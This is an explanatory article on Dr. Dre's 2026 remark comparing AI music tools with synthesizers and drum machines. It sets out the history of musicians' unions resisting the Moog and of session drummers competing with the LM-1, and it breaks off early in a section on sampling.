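# Dr. Dre's comparison of AI music with synthesizers and drum machines

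## What Dr. Dre said about AI in the New York Times

Dr. Dre, the American rapper and record producer, told the New York Times in August 2026 that he uses artificial intelligence (AI) when he makes music and does not see it as a threat. He said people who object to it sound like people who would have objected to the drum machine or the synthesizer. A synthesizer produces sound electronically, and a drum machine plays back rhythms that a musician has programmed. Both are now ordinary studio equipment, so the comparison suggests that AI will become ordinary too.

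Dre started out as a club DJ in and around Compton, California, co-founded the rap group N.W.A and released his first solo album in 1992, according to *Jimmy Iovine and Andre “Dr. Dre” Young*, a pair of short biographies from the University of Southern California. Jimmy Iovine, who gave the interview with him, co-founded Interscope Records, the label that backed Dre's solo albums. In 2006 the two men launched Beats Electronics, a headphone company that later added a streaming service. Apple bought it in 2014 for $3 billion, its largest purchase at the time (The Wall Street Journal, 2016). As part of the deal, Iovine became an executive overseeing Apple Music, Apple's streaming service. He was still there in January 2018, when Vanian (2018) reported that he denied planning to leave. Dre took an official "senior role", according to Fortune (2015).

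It is hard to infer a motive from these ties. Apple Music has announced that it will label AI songs later in 2026, so the connection to Apple gives neither man an obvious reason to promote them. Dre's own finances may matter more, because if AI lowers musicians' earnings, it will affect him less than almost anyone else in the trade. The Next Web's *Dr Dre says only people who struggle to create are scared* reports that Shamrock Holdings and Universal Music Group paid him more than $200 million in 2023 for a bundle of assets that included some of his income from music. In 2026 Forbes put his fortune at about $1 billion.

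### The interview

The conversation was about business and innovation, and AI was one topic among several. Dre arrived late, when Iovine was already praising the technology, according to the music site Stereogum. Iovine had called himself "very pro-AI in music creation" and said he did not "see the downside at all". He conceded that there would be some "crappy music", but said that there is crappy music now and that "when gifted people have AI, they're going to make better records". He blamed the public hostility on AI companies' poor communication. In October 2023 he had been more guarded. He already expected AI to be "massive in songwriting", but he would not call it good or bad, according to We Rave You's *Jimmy Iovine predicts the future landscape of tomorrow’s music industry* (2023). In his comments about crappy music, he also addressed only quality and not quantity, which is what most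 worries the streaming services.

When Iovine told Dre what they were discussing, Dre said he saw no threat in AI. He thought those who did were "the people who have trouble creating". He said that a few days earlier he had told some opponents of AI, "you sound like the person that would have been against the drum machine". Speaking to the interviewer, he added the synthesizer to the comparison. He called AI "a new tool for creativity" and said some people are afraid of learning new things. When the interviewer asked whether he was using it in his own work, he said yes, "as a tool to see what it would do with what I just did".

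Dre's last claim was that other producers use AI secretly. Iovine had said that there were a lot of "closet" AI producers, and Dre agreed: "They're using it, they just don't want to admit it." Iovine also named Timbaland, who had gone public well before, with an AI entertainment company that Michigan Public's *Timbaland's AI music project is a ghost in a misguided machine* (2025) criticised at length. Tom's Guide's *I think the only people that see it as a threat* attributes the remarks about Timbaland and the closet to Dre, but MusicRadar's *Dr Dre has words for those who oppose the use of AI* and the trade magazine Mix's *Dr. Dre, Jimmy Iovine Advocate for Use of AI Tools* (2026) both credit the word "closet" to Iovine. Neither man named the secret users or said how many there were. Both know a great many producers, though, and even Stereogum, which disliked nearly everything else in the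 interview, found this part "sadly plausible".

The Next Web pointed out that Dre did not name the software he uses or say whether any record he has released contains AI work. Neither he nor Iovine mentioned training data, the recordings and lyrics from which these systems learn, which is the subject of most of the lawsuits against their makers. The only chatbot request Dre described was about how to gain muscle and lose fat at the same time, and according to MusicRadar, he said he learned nothing he did not already know.

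Much of the coverage claimed more than this. Bland (2026), in *Dr. Dre Embraces AI to Create Music, Criticizes Those Who Don’t*, wrote that Dre uses AI to make beats, but Dre's quoted answer does not mention beats. Catlin wrote in the summary line of *Dr. Dre Is Using AI To Make Music* (2026) that anyone against AI has "trouble creating". Dre's later suggestion that opponents are afraid of learning gives this reading some support, but he said "trouble creating" only of people who see AI as a threat. A songwriter may well oppose AI because she wants payment for the use of her recordings, without fearing for her own talent.

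### From separating stems to generating songs

Tom Bedford pointed out in TechRadar's *'I'm embracing it'* that "I use AI" could mean Dre generates entire tracks, isolates parts of existing recordings, or simply organises his files.

Isolating parts of a recording is the least controversial use of AI in music. AI software can estimate a finished mix's stems, which are its separate layers, such as the drums or the vocal. Paul McCartney used the technique on a Beatles song. IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Considering Generative AI in Art and Content Creation* (2026) describes a more routine need among engineers. Demand is growing for spatial mixes, in which sounds seem to come from all around the listener, but many of the old stereo masters used to make them have no surviving stems. The wider sound field also exposes bad edits and tuning problems that a stereo mix would hide. Software that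 does this repair work doesn't compose anything. The same article warns against automating for its own sake and quotes Ge Wang, a professor at Stanford: "What if the point of art is that we actually make it?"

Some musicians use AI for ideas. Ben Camp, who teaches at Berklee College of Music, finds it most helpful for brainstorming when a song is about 80 percent finished and one thing isn't working, according to Berklee's *Artistry in the Algorithms*. A chatbot can suggest a line or a rhyme, which the writer can use or reject.

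A generative music model goes much further. Its developers train it on many recordings, and it produces new audio from a text description, a recording or both. A producer can give it an unfinished beat and hear what it generates. Someone with no musical training can type a sentence and receive a complete song with vocals. Both people may use the same model, so it is more useful to distinguish between tracks than between programs. An AI-assisted track is made mainly by people, who use AI for part of the work. In a fully AI-generated track, a model produces all or almost all of the sound, including any vocals, even if a person wrote the words. Fully AI-generated tracks have already found large audiences. Tom's Guide lists "Dust on the Wind" by the Velvet Sundown, which reached number one on Spotify's Viral 50 in Britain, Norway and Sweden, and "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, which topped Billboard's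 chart of country download sales.

Dre's one sentence about his practice fits the example of the producer with the beat. "What I just did" means that he starts from his own music, and wanting to see what the software "would do" with it suggests a generative model more than a file organiser or a stem separator. It is unknown whether he keeps any of the output. The finished record is AI-assisted if he keeps a bass line, for example, but contains no AI sound if he deletes everything after listening. He doesn't describe or defend a song that a model made from a typed request.

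TechRadar's headline is therefore an awkward fit, because it describes Dre as defending "AI music" while most streaming services are "ousting slop from their libraries". Slop is a disparaging word for low-effort AI output made in bulk, and the streaming services use it without a fixed definition. A track that a producer has worked on for a month is not slop merely because a model supplied its strings. The article itself is more careful. Most of the measures it lists are tags, filters and withheld royalties, and the only outright ban is at the music store Bandcamp. Bedford thinks Dre is very unlikely to break the existing rules.

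### The comparison as an argument

Dre gave his comparison as a retort in a remembered conversation. Written out as an argument, it needs three premises:

1. Musicians resisted the drum machine and the synthesizer when these were new.
2. That resistance was mistaken.
3. AI is like those machines in the ways that matter.

If all three claims are true, resistance to AI is also mistaken. The first is historically documented, and even hostile writers covering the interview tend to accept it.

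The second is less simple than it looks, because opponents of a new machine can be wrong about its effect on music but right about its effect on musicians' jobs. Decades of good records made with drum machines are evidence against a 1980 prediction that the machines would ruin popular music, but they don't refute a prediction that drummers would lose studio work. Dre did not say which kind of opponent he had in mind.

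Most of the dispute is over the third premise. A drum machine plays the pattern somebody programs, while a generative model can produce a finished song for someone who has made almost no decisions about it. Its developers also trained it on other musicians' recordings, often without permission. A defender of Dre can fairly answer that the first difference doesn't apply to him, since he supplies the music and judges the result. The comparison could therefore hold for AI-assisted work but fail for fully AI-generated tracks. The second difference is harder to dismiss, because the model was trained on the same recordings no matter who uses it.

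The remark about "trouble creating" is a guess at why people object to AI, separate from this argument. Even if the guess is correct, AI could still do harm. Cheap generated music may replace the very musicians who already struggle to find work, and they may struggle because they can't get paid for their music, even though they have no trouble creating it.

### Responses from other musicians and critics

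Other musicians have also compared AI to older music technology. The rapper Tyga, defending AI-generated synthesizer parts on his own album, compared them to Auto-Tune, the pitch-correction software that some singers opposed and others built a style on. The electronic duo Two Shell had already made the comparison with synthesizers and drum machines, which is partly why Stereogum called Dre's argument "instantly tired". Stereogum's other criticism was that two extremely rich men with no impactful music in decades were trying to repair the AI companies' public image. Stereogum was questioning their motives, as Dre did with his critics, and this doesn't refute any of his three premises, though it is fair to notice how little either man stands to lose.

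Several successful producers don't easily fit Dre's account of the opposition. Jack Antonoff called making music "a holy process" and insulted people who use AI for it. Flying Lotus advised younger producers to keep playing their instruments because he expected one-click music to make human performance more valuable, a prediction that hardly suggests fear. Madonna told Vogue Italia in June 2026 that "algorithms and artificial intelligence are the opposite of taking risks", which to her makes them the opposite of making art. Paste's *Madonna speaks out against the use of AI* (2026) shows that she was talking about an industry in which a record deal depends on a singer's follower count. She was objecting to caution, and a producer who puts his own half-finished track through a model to be surprised by the result could claim to be taking a risk.

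Mick Jagger's view is closer to Dre's than Madonna's is. "If someone wants to make music by AI, go ahead," he told Billboard in July 2026, provided the work is original and has the person's own thoughts in it. Stereogum's *Mick Jagger Talks Olivia Rodrigo, AI Music* (2026) quotes him and his bandmate Keith Richards, who was less enthusiastic and wanted new input instead of "more and more copying and synthesizing". Jagger has said that AI can "unstick" a blocked writer, although when he asked it for help with an album title he got "such rubbish", according to The Next Web's *Mick Jagger says AI is fine for musicians*. He does not accept songs made from scratch in the style of the Rolling Stones, or a copy of his voice. This objection bears on the third premise because a drum machine can't imitate his voice.

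The A.V. Club argued that his condition is impossible to meet because any model that can make music has learned from a large amount of existing music, so its output always copies somebody, even when it does not copy the Stones. The article describes the software as chopping up old songs and reassembling them, which oversimplifies the process. A model generates new audio from patterns it learned in training, and a given output need not contain a piece of any particular recording. But the objection does not depend on that description, because the developer still needs a huge number of other people's recordings before the model can produce anything, while the makers of the first synthesizers needed none.

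## The synthesizer and the unions that tried to restrict it

Robert Moog, an American engineer, built the first parts of his synthesizer in 1964. By the end of the decade American musicians were worried that the instrument would take their work, and in 1982 a London branch of the British Musicians' Union voted to ban synthesizers. Many later retellings wrongly describe the London vote as a national ban, and they usually make the musicians' reasons sound weaker than they were.

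### How an analogue synthesizer makes a note

An analogue synthesizer produces an electrical signal that a loudspeaker turns into sound. Pinch and Trocco (1998), in *The Social Construction of the Early Electronic Music Synthesizer*, describe Moog's machine as a set of separate modules, which the player links together rather as an operator once linked calls at a telephone exchange. Voltages pass between the modules and control what each one does. A simple note takes four steps:

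1. The player presses a key, and the keyboard sends out a voltage that depends on the key. On a Moog each additional volt raises the pitch by an octave, which doubles the frequency. If one key gives 220 vibrations a second, the key an octave higher sends one more volt and gives 440.
2. An oscillator produces a wave that repeats at that frequency. The player chooses its shape. A sine wave has a single frequency and sounds pure, while a sawtooth wave also contains a long series of overtones, the higher frequencies that give a sound its colour, and is bright and buzzy.
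3. A filter takes some of the overtones away. The usual kind weakens everything above a frequency that the player sets, so the same sawtooth can become quite dull.
4. An amplifier controls the loudness by following another voltage, the envelope, which rises and falls with each note. The player sets its attack (how long the note takes to reach full volume), its decay (how long it then takes to settle), its sustain (the level it holds while the key is down) and its release (how long it takes to fade afterwards). A fast attack with no sustain sounds plucked, and a slow attack sounds more like a bow on a string.

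Modules can also control one another. If the player connects a very slow oscillator to the pitch control of a faster one, the pitch wavers, an effect called vibrato.

The machine supplies no melody or harmony of its own. Early Moogs could play only one note at a time, so a musician who wanted a chord had to record each note separately on tape. Their oscillators drifted with the temperature. Jon Weiss, who delivered Moog's instruments and taught buyers to use them, told Pinch and Trocco that a musician who found a good sound had to record it immediately, because the same settings might not produce it the next day.

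A synthesizer did not need a keyboard. Moog also offered a strip that the player stroked with a finger, and Don Buchla, who was building synthesizers independently in San Francisco, rejected the conventional keyboard because he thought it would push composers towards ordinary tunes and imitations of violins and saxophones. But most customers wanted keys, and Moog supplied them. The keyboard made the synthesizer convenient for parts that a violinist or horn player would otherwise have played, and those parts went to keyboard players. The Christian Science Monitor's *Synthesizers* reported from a conference in 1983 that some musicians now favoured controlling the machine with a guitar or a trumpet. If that had become standard, trumpeters could have played the synthesizer using the skills they already had.

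### The American restriction on the Moog

Few people outside universities used a synthesizer before Wendy Carlos released *Switched-On Bach*, an album recorded on a Moog, in 1968. It became one of the best-selling classical records ever, and commercial producers rushed to buy the machine. According to Pinch and Trocco, Moog's New York representative, Walter Sear, sold forty large systems to producers there in 1969, and his West Coast counterpart sold even more. A complete system cost about $10,000. Producers also hired session musicians, who play on recordings by the job, so those musicians understandably took notice.

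The first dispute arose when Moog took his synthesizer on the *Today* show, and the electricians' union and the musicians' union disagreed about whose member should switch it on and operate it. Worries about jobs followed. The usual account is that the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the main musicians' union in the United States and Canada, negotiated a restriction that kept the Moog out of commercial work for a time around 1969. Sear then persuaded the AFM that the synthesizer needed a skilled player, and the union accepted synthesizer players as a category of musician.

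If this account is right, the American restriction was official in a way that the later British motion was not, because the union had negotiated it. Its scope is unclear, since "commercial work" could mean advertising jingles or studio recording in general, but it was probably narrow, brief or weakly enforced. Pinch and Trocco, who interviewed many of the people involved, describe the worries and the television dispute but not a restriction. The sales figures don't suggest an effective general ban either. In 1969 Moog's company made the only profit of its years in Trumansburg, New York, and in the spring of 1970 a studio near Los Angeles still reported that every group who came in wanted to use its Moog. The market for the large systems did collapse in 1970, but Pinch and Trocco attribute this to the industry's disappointment with Carlos's many imitators.

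The AFM had imposed harsher restrictions before. Elijah Wald's *Timeline of Labor Issues in the U.S. Music Industry* records that in 1937 its Chicago branch forbade members to make records without special permission. The ban lasted a year, cost local musicians an estimated $150,000 in wages and drove several recording companies out of the city. In the 1910s, the union had taken a milder approach, letting its branches demand that a member operate any machine that replaced an orchestra. Accepting synthesizer players was a similar solution, because the new job at least went to a musician.

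Moog thought the union had misunderstood his invention. He said its officials imagined that pressing a button marked "Jascha Heifetz", after the violinist, would produce a superb violin performance. He was right that no such button existed, and the failure of Carlos's imitators supports Sear's argument about skill, though Sear, who also played the tuba in Broadway shows, was selling the machines. A generative music model comes much closer to that button. But even in 1969, Sear's argument answered only part of the worry, because a machine that requires a very skilled player can still leave nine others without work.

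### The 1982 motion in London

The early Moogs were hard to use on stage. Mother Mallard, an early synthesizer band, took so long to reconnect their modules that they showed cartoons between pieces. Large synthesizers mostly stayed in studios until compact models appeared in the early 1970s, according to the National Music Centre's *Chris Swansen Moog*. By 1982 musicians could tour with synthesizers, which now threatened live orchestral work as well as recording sessions.

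The American singer Barry Manilow toured Britain in January 1982 with synthesizer players in place of the orchestra from his previous tour. On 23 May, the Central London Branch of the Musicians' Union responded with a motion to ban synthesizers, according to *The UK Musicians Union tried to ban synths 40 years ago today* (Duxson, 2022). MusicRadar's *The union passed a motion to ban the use of synths* quotes the author Dylan Jones, who says the motion covered synthesizers, drum machines and any electronic devices "capable of recreating the sounds of conventional musical instruments". Jones adds that the union was particularly concerned about London's West End theatres, where it imagined technicians filling the orchestra pits.

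The complaint was that Manilow had used synthesizers to stand in for an orchestra. But the motion applied to instruments based on what they could do, so it would also have stopped a player who made only sounds that no violin or trumpet could produce.

A single branch could not make policy for the whole union, and Duxson reports that the ban never became official policy. Other accounts make this easy to miss. Four Four's *On this day in 1982 the music industry tried to ban synthesisers* (2026) describes a vote by "delegates", which suggests a national conference. MusicRadar first writes that the union itself passed the motion, and only later mentions that it was never policy.

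The national executive committee took up the question in November, but the two accounts of its decision conflict. MusicRadar describes a resolution to ban synthesizers, while Duxson describes a much more nuanced resolution on their use. The best evidence for choosing between them is an interview with John Morton, the union's general secretary, in One Two Testing's *Overtones* (1985). When the interviewer asked whether the union wanted synthesizers banned, Morton said that members' complaints about them did not represent a policy. He was concerned about staffing, and said that if an engagement was worth ten people, ten people ought to be working on it.

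Morton thought bands could legitimately use synthesizers however they liked. He had never heard anyone object even to creating a string quartet on a Fairlight, an early computer-based instrument. But he objected to a commercial arranger who hired two string players and a synthesizer to accompany a singer, clearly to avoid paying for a full string section. The interviewer noted that nobody seemed to have written this distinction down, and suspected that Morton was making up some of the policy as he spoke.

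Morton had an interest in making the union look modern, but he also counted synthesizer players and drum machine operators among the session musicians it represented. A union would be unlikely to represent people whose instruments it had banned, so Duxson's version of the November resolution is more plausible than MusicRadar's.

Both nevertheless say that the union lifted its ban in the late 1990s, and MusicRadar gives the year as 1997. The union may have withdrawn the November resolution then, but neither explains what the union withdrew. MusicRadar found no reports of anyone enforcing a ban in the meantime. The motion's clearest effect was on the union's reputation. Some synthesizer players briefly formed a rival body, the Union of Sound Synthesists, and members of the music press called the London branch "MU loonies".

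From 1965 to 1978, the union maintained an embargo on recording library music, the stock music that film and television producers license. *Under suspicion* (Roy, 2023) reconstructs the embargo from unpublished archives. In the 1980s the union was still willing to use its power over live shows, but it bargained over the details. When the skater Robin Cousins planned a touring ice show with taped music, the union told him to use an orchestra. He refused, and the show did not go ahead. Morton said afterwards that the union would probably have settled for a tape made specially for the show, plus a little work for a live band, perhaps in the interval. The skaters Torvill and Dean had already agreed to commission a new tape for their show.

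### Objections about art and objections about work

Some opponents argued that the synthesizer was bad for music. Q107's *How Synthesizers Cost Jobs in the Early 80s* says the union in London complained that music was "being threatened as an artform", but it gives no source for the quotation. The songwriters Elvis Costello and Ian Dury publicly said they disliked synthesizer acts, according to the music site The Electricity Club. More than a decade earlier, Time's *Instruments Into Our Lives with Moog* had described the sounds of the new electronic instruments as "buzzes, bleeps and squawks", though it suggested their makers might prove to be the Stradivaris of electronic music.

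Musicians answered most of these objections with later records. Moog recalled that people in the music business had thought nobody could play expressively on a synthesizer or make it swing, and Carlos changed many of their minds with one album. The Beatles used a Moog on *Abbey Road*, and by the early 1980s whole genres depended on synthesizers. A narrower artistic objection, to using synthesizers to imitate other instruments, has lasted longer. Weiss saw no point in imitating a French horn on a synthesizer when one could hire a French horn player. In 2013 the film composer Carl Davis was still complaining that synthesized orchestral soundtracks lacked "the heart" of symphonic music, according to MusicRadar. Neither man's objection applies to a synthesizer playing sounds of its own.

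The objection about work had a precedent in talking pictures. Morton said they had wiped out hundreds of cinema orchestras, and nobody would now argue that films should have stayed silent. In *Screen Tests*, Izod quotes a warning that the union's journal printed in 1925, some three years before sound films reached Britain: "No organisation can stand against the public tastes, caprice, and fashion". Union members in 1982 had good reason to fear similar job losses from synthesizers.

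MusicRadar and Four Four both reply that synthesizers of that period imitated orchestral instruments badly. They did, but an imitation only has to satisfy the person paying. Manilow was evidently satisfied with his, and the players lost the tour. Pinch and Trocco write that engineers eventually made synthesizers that were, for most purposes, indistinguishable from conventional instruments. This improvement strengthened the economic case against synthesizers even as it weakened the artistic one.

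### Orchestral and theatre work afterwards

It is hard to say how much work string, brass and theatre players lost. Morton and the later accounts of the 1982 motion don't give a figure, and neither do Pinch and Trocco, who write about the instrument's design. A useful figure would also have to separate the effect of synthesizers from that of taped accompaniment and changing tastes. The Manilow tour shows that some players were replaced, but it isn't a sound basis for estimating a national loss.

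Theatre musicians were still resisting electronic replacements more than twenty years later. Lennon (2005), in *Delegates to AFM*, reports that the AFM's convention voted unanimously to take whatever steps were necessary to ban the virtual orchestra machine, a computer system that plays the parts of absent musicians. The union expected the machine to be a central issue in its coming talks with American theatre producers over touring shows. Touring productions evidently still employed enough live players for the union to have jobs to defend. But the AFM's national convention now backed the kind of ban that only a branch had supported in London.

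Some of the replacement technology has created work for the players it imitates. Software companies hire orchestras to record sample libraries, collections of notes and phrases that composers can arrange on a computer. MusicRadar attended a session in Berlin and heard no complaints from the orchestra about technology, but this is weak evidence about the profession because these players had been hired. A library can be sold to any number of composers, and some will use it instead of hiring a string section, so one recording session may eliminate several jobs for other players.

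The AFM now wants consent and compensation when companies use its members' recordings for AI. *Musicians Take On A.I* (Elsila, 2026) describes a rally in Times Square on 11 March 2026, as the union began negotiations with Sony, Universal, Warner and Hollywood Records. The slogan was "If A.I. learns, we should earn!" Musicians who record a sample library can already bargain for both consent and compensation, because the library's maker has to hire them before it has anything to sell.

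## The drum machine and session drummers

Roger Linn, a guitarist in Los Angeles, hired a drummer to record sounds for the LM-1 Drum Computer, which he released in 1980. It was the first drum machine to play recordings of real drums, so session drummers now had to compete with a machine that sounded like their own instrument. The Japanese company Roland released the TR-808 the same year. It synthesized its drums and sounded much less like a drum kit, but hip-hop producers came to prefer it.

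### How a programmable drum machine works

Early rhythm machines let the user choose from a fixed list of beats, such as a waltz or a bossa nova. Smith (2024), in *Beatbox*, traces them to the Wurlitzer SideMan of 1959, in which a motor turned a wheel whose contacts set off the sounds. The machines were crude, and musicians seldom used them in studios, but in 1967 the British Musicians' Union was already warning against "robot drummers". In 1978 Roland put a microprocessor in its CR-78, which let users create and store their own rhythms. An advertisement for it showed two bored musicians waiting for their drummer, who was late again.

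A programmable drum machine stores a rhythm as a grid. Each row is a drum, and each column is one of the 16 equal steps in a bar. The programmer chooses which drums are on at each step, and the machine runs through the steps at a steady speed, playing those drums. For a plain rock beat, the programmer might put the bass drum on steps 1 and 9, the snare on 5 and 13, and the hi-hat (a pair of small cymbals) on every odd-numbered step. At 120 beats a minute, each step lasts an eighth of a second and the bar lasts two seconds.

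Four bars of 16 steps with three drums give 4 × 16 × 3 = 192 on-or-off choices. That allows 2 to the power of 192 different patterns, a number with 58 digits. The programmer, not the machine, makes all 192 choices, including the decision to leave a step silent. But someone who wants the same bar four times can make 48 choices for one bar and repeat it, and someone who plays a stock beat is using choices that another person made. In Reverb's *Roger Linn on Drum Samples, Prince, and Unlocking Virtuosity in Electronic Music*, Linn said he admired Prince for programming unusual beats and detuning the drums when he could have selected a stock pattern and pressed play.

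The LM-1 also let a musician tap the rhythm in by hand. Its timing correction then moved each hit to the nearest step, so a snare hit slightly late played back exactly on the beat. Linn also added an adjustable "shuffle" because Leon Russell, a singer and pianist he had toured with, taught him that much of a drummer's feel comes from how long they delay every second note. In the rock beat above, the steps are 125 milliseconds apart. If the musician also puts the hi-hat on the even steps and delays those by 40 milliseconds, the gaps alternate between 165 and 85 milliseconds, and the beat begins to swing.

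Memory was very expensive in 1980, and recorded sound needs far more of it than the grid does. The grid's 192 choices fit into 24 bytes. The LM-1 used 28,000 eight-bit measurements for each second of sound, according to the National Music Centre, so a half-second drum hit needs 14,000 bytes, and a continuous recording of the four-bar beat, which lasts eight seconds, would need 224,000. Linn therefore stored one short recording of each drum and used the grid to set when each one played. He also borrowed a method from telephone systems that fits a wider range of loudness into eight bits, as he explained in Sound on Sound's *The Return Of Roger Linn*.

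The TR-808 had 11 synthesized voices, according to Raygum, and contained no recordings. It made its sounds with the same kinds of parts as a synthesizer. A bass drum can be a low tone that fades, and a snare can be a shorter tone mixed with a burst of noise. Sound on Sound describes the sounds of such analogue machines as "alien interpretations of acoustic drums".

### The drummer inside the LM-1

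The drummer was Art Wood, a session player and friend of Linn's who had been in bands with him. The drummer was long rumoured to be someone more famous, such as Steve Gadd or Jeff Porcaro, but Linn told Reverb that "it was all Art". In the earlier interview with Sound on Sound, he had said it was "mostly" Wood, adding that other leading musicians had their own sounds made into chips and let him include them in his library. The two statements may both be right if Wood played the original set and the other musicians' sounds were added later.

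Linn remembered the sessions as hilarious, because Wood would set up his drums, hit one once or twice and leave. Matrixsynth's *Roger Linn* (2025) reports that Linn "hired" him and that they recorded in Linn's closet, which suggests a paid but very informal job. Wood's fee is unknown, as is whether he received a royalty. As with an orchestral sample library, his few recorded hits could be used on any number of records. Linn's comparison of his sales figures in Attack Magazine implies that he sold only about 500 LM-1s, but buyers used them on Michael Jackson's *Thriller*, Hall & Oates's "Maneater" and the Human League's "Don't You Want Me".

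In December 2024 the equipment company Behringer released a machine that copied Linn's drum sounds. Linn (2025), in *Roger's thoughts on the Behringer "LmDrum"*, complained that nobody had asked his permission and questioned whether the copying was ethical, even if it was legal. He also wrote that Wood and the artists who made the old sounds famous had probably contributed more to their value than he had. Another company, GForce, asked Linn before selling software with his sounds and offered him a small royalty, which he declined, but he doesn't mention an offer to Wood.

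Wood agreed to record sounds for his friend's machine, whereas AI developers have often trained on recordings without asking the players. The LM-1 is therefore a reasonable precedent for getting a musician's consent, but a poor one for setting his pay. Wood also could not consent for other drummers, who had to compete with his recordings.

### Drummers who lost work and drummers who programmed

By January 1985, some drummers thought of Jimmy Bralower as "the enemy" because he made his living programming drum machines for records, according to Modern Drummer's *Jimmy Bralower* (1985). Bralower, a drummer himself, told the Los Angeles Times in *Beat at their own game* (2003) that his first encounter with a TR-808 was "a very threatening moment", since it could play rhythms he could not. He learned to program out of desperation about his career and came to love it.

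In *Jimmy Bralower*, a later interview with Amendola, Bralower explains why this worked so well. He was trying to get hired at the Power Station, a New York studio where the other session drummers included Gadd. He thought he was very good, but not as good as they were. The studio's clients wanted to use their Linn machines, but nobody knew how to operate them, so he became the drummer who could. He went on to work with Peter Gabriel, Madonna and Cyndi Lauper. Programming also changed how he thought about drum parts. A drummer usually stops playing the hi-hat to play a fill, the short flourish between sections, but Bralower found that this sounded wrong on a machine, so he began to imagine a drummer with three hands.

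Other drummers were less happy. Bralower recalled that some wanted to throw his machine through the control-room window and some cried in the corner. A few producers were embarrassed and asked if they could leave his name off the credits.

The losses are harder to measure. Hal Blaine, who played on 42 number-one songs, told the Los Angeles Times that his phone stopped ringing in the decade after the early 1970s, as drum machines arrived and fashions changed. He had to sell most of his gold records and said he would be homeless without his pension. But if most of his work disappeared in the 1970s, the LM-1 can't have been the cause, and Smith's account suggests that the cruder machines of that decade were little used in studios. Rock bands who played on their own records had also been reducing the demand for session players since the 1960s. People often tell stories like Blaine's about drum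 machines, but his is weaker evidence that the machines replaced session drummers than it first appears.

Rick Marotta's account fits the dates better. He had recorded with Steely Dan and Aretha Franklin, and once had more offers than he could accept. By 2003 he said he could not make a living from sessions alone, so he was composing music for television comedies, and another well-known drummer of his generation was working at a car dealership.

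The same article gives employment figures, but only for players of all instruments combined. Local 47, the Los Angeles branch of the American Federation of Musicians, once had 16,000 members and by 2003 had fewer than 9,000. Its count of musicians contracted for sound recordings fell from more than 30,000 to 23,500 in about five years. That count is much larger than the membership, presumably because it includes a musician each time he was hired. Neither figure isolates the 1980s, and the branch was also losing film and television work to cheaper places abroad. In 1988 The Christian Science Monitor's *Machines behind the music* reported that studio and theatre musicians said machines were taking their jobs, but it gave no number. Some session drummers almost certainly lost a good deal of work to drum machines, but any estimate of how many would be a guess.

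### The return of live players

Some records used both drum machines and live drummers. For Steve Winwood's "Higher Love", Bralower programmed the machines, then John "JR" Robinson loosened up the track with live drums. During the 1980s producers also asked Robinson to make his acoustic drums sound like machines, and he carried electronic equipment to sessions to do so. By the early 2000s, he said in Modern Drummer's *In The Loop With The Pros*, every session call he had received for two years was for acoustic drums only, and he felt "like a real drummer again".

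Vinnie Colaiuta told the magazine that producers were hiring him to replace programmed loops or to play along with them. Kenny Aronoff had made ten albums that year, but his job had changed. He used to work out arrangements in the studio with a full band. Now a songwriter built most of the record at home with programmed drums, and Aronoff came in near the end to record eight or nine songs in two days. Melissa Etheridge had spent a couple of months on an album this way before she and her producer decided it lacked a live feel and called him.

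These men were among the most successful session drummers in the world, and the magazine had asked them because they still had work. Their evidence shows that producers still wanted live drumming after they had a cheap alternative. It can't show that drummers one or two levels below them got their jobs back. Aronoff's two days also suggest that even a top drummer might now get less studio time from each album.

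### Hip-hop and Dre's early records

Hip-hop producers wanted drum machines for their distinctive sounds more than as imitations of drummers. The TR-808's bass drum was a deep boom that no drum kit made, and the producer Arthur Baker used it on Afrika Bambaataa and the Soulsonic Force's "Planet Rock" in 1982. DJ Jazzy Jeff said in 99% Invisible's *All About That Bass* that he and his contemporaries looked for the machines they had heard on early hip-hop records and wanted an 808 most of all.

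Dre learned to make records among people who used this equipment. Alonzo Williams, who formed the World Class Wreckin' Cru and brought Dre into it, told LAist about a studio where "you could sit there and tap and make drum sounds". Arabian Prince, who performed with the Wreckin' Cru and later worked with N.W.A alongside Dre, had wondered where the boom on other people's records came from until he heard someone playing an 808 in a shop, according to Red Bull Music Academy's *Key Tracks* (2014). "So we bought one, and started messing with it," he said.

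These recollections show that drum machines were ordinary tools for the people Dre started out with, so his comparison has some basis in experience. They don't identify the machine on any particular record of his or show that he programmed it himself. A group led by DJs probably had no drummer for a machine to replace. By the time of N.W.A, rap producers were also reusing pieces of existing records, which raised different objections.

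### New styles and lost income

The drum machine supports Dre's comparison better than the synthesizer does, because it let people who could not have played the part themselves make records. Smith argues that it let people who had never held drumsticks create rhythms, and that rap, techno and house developed around such instruments. The producer Rick Rubin told the Los Angeles Times that anyone with a good idea for a beat could now hear it at its best, so the idea mattered more than the skill. Drummers also benefited. According to MusicRadar, Jimmy Jam, who produced Janet Jackson's records with Terry Lewis, started as a drummer and took up the machine when many others saw it as a threat.

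The LM-1 was less accessible to newcomers than some other drum machines. It cost $5,000, and Stevie Wonder and Fleetwood Mac were among those who paid deposits on it. But many of the later records made with drum machines would never have employed a session drummer. Martin Gore of Depeche Mode, whom Smith cites, could not say what advantage the machines had over a live drummer, because his band had only used machines. If Musicians' Union members in London had succeeded in banning the machines in 1982, they would have prevented some of this music without creating any jobs.

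The best reply is that, even if all of this is true, the drummers who lost income were mostly not the people who gained. Bruce MacDonald of Berklee College of Music told The Christian Science Monitor in 1988 that music was seeing "a burgeoning amateur experience and a shrinking professional experience". Smith could still be right that the machines did not make drummers obsolete, since an occupation can survive with fewer people in it.

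A defender of Dre could say that the drummers should have learned to program, which was good advice for one drummer but would have worked less well if all of them had taken it. Jim Keltner, another leading session drummer, gave that advice in the 1970s to a colleague who was leaving Los Angeles because drum machines were taking his work. Keltner told him to buy one instead of going home to Tulsa. Bralower prospered partly because hardly anyone else in New York could do what he did, and he would have had less work if every drummer in the city had followed him. Many producers also learned to program their own beats, so they didn't need to hire a programmer either.

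## Sampling and the court case over an N.W.A. record

Dre named the drum machine and the synthesizer but not the sampler, which hip-hop producers used to build new songs out of old records. In one respect, the sampler is the older machine most like AI, because it uses other people's recordings. It is also an awkward precedent for him, because the record companies and publishers who objected to sampling got much of what they wanted, and one of the court decisions they won concerned a record he co-produced.

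### How a sampler copies a sound

Like the LM-1 drum machine, a sampler stores a sound as a series of numbers and plays it back when the producer presses a key or pad. But with a sampler, the producer can record any sound, including a few seconds of somebody else's record.

The producer can then alter the copy. Playing the numbers back at half speed lowers the pitch by an octave and makes the sound last twice as long. Playing them about 6 percent faster raises the pitch by a semitone, the smallest step on a piano. The producer can also trim the sound, filter out some of its frequencies, or loop it so that it repeats.

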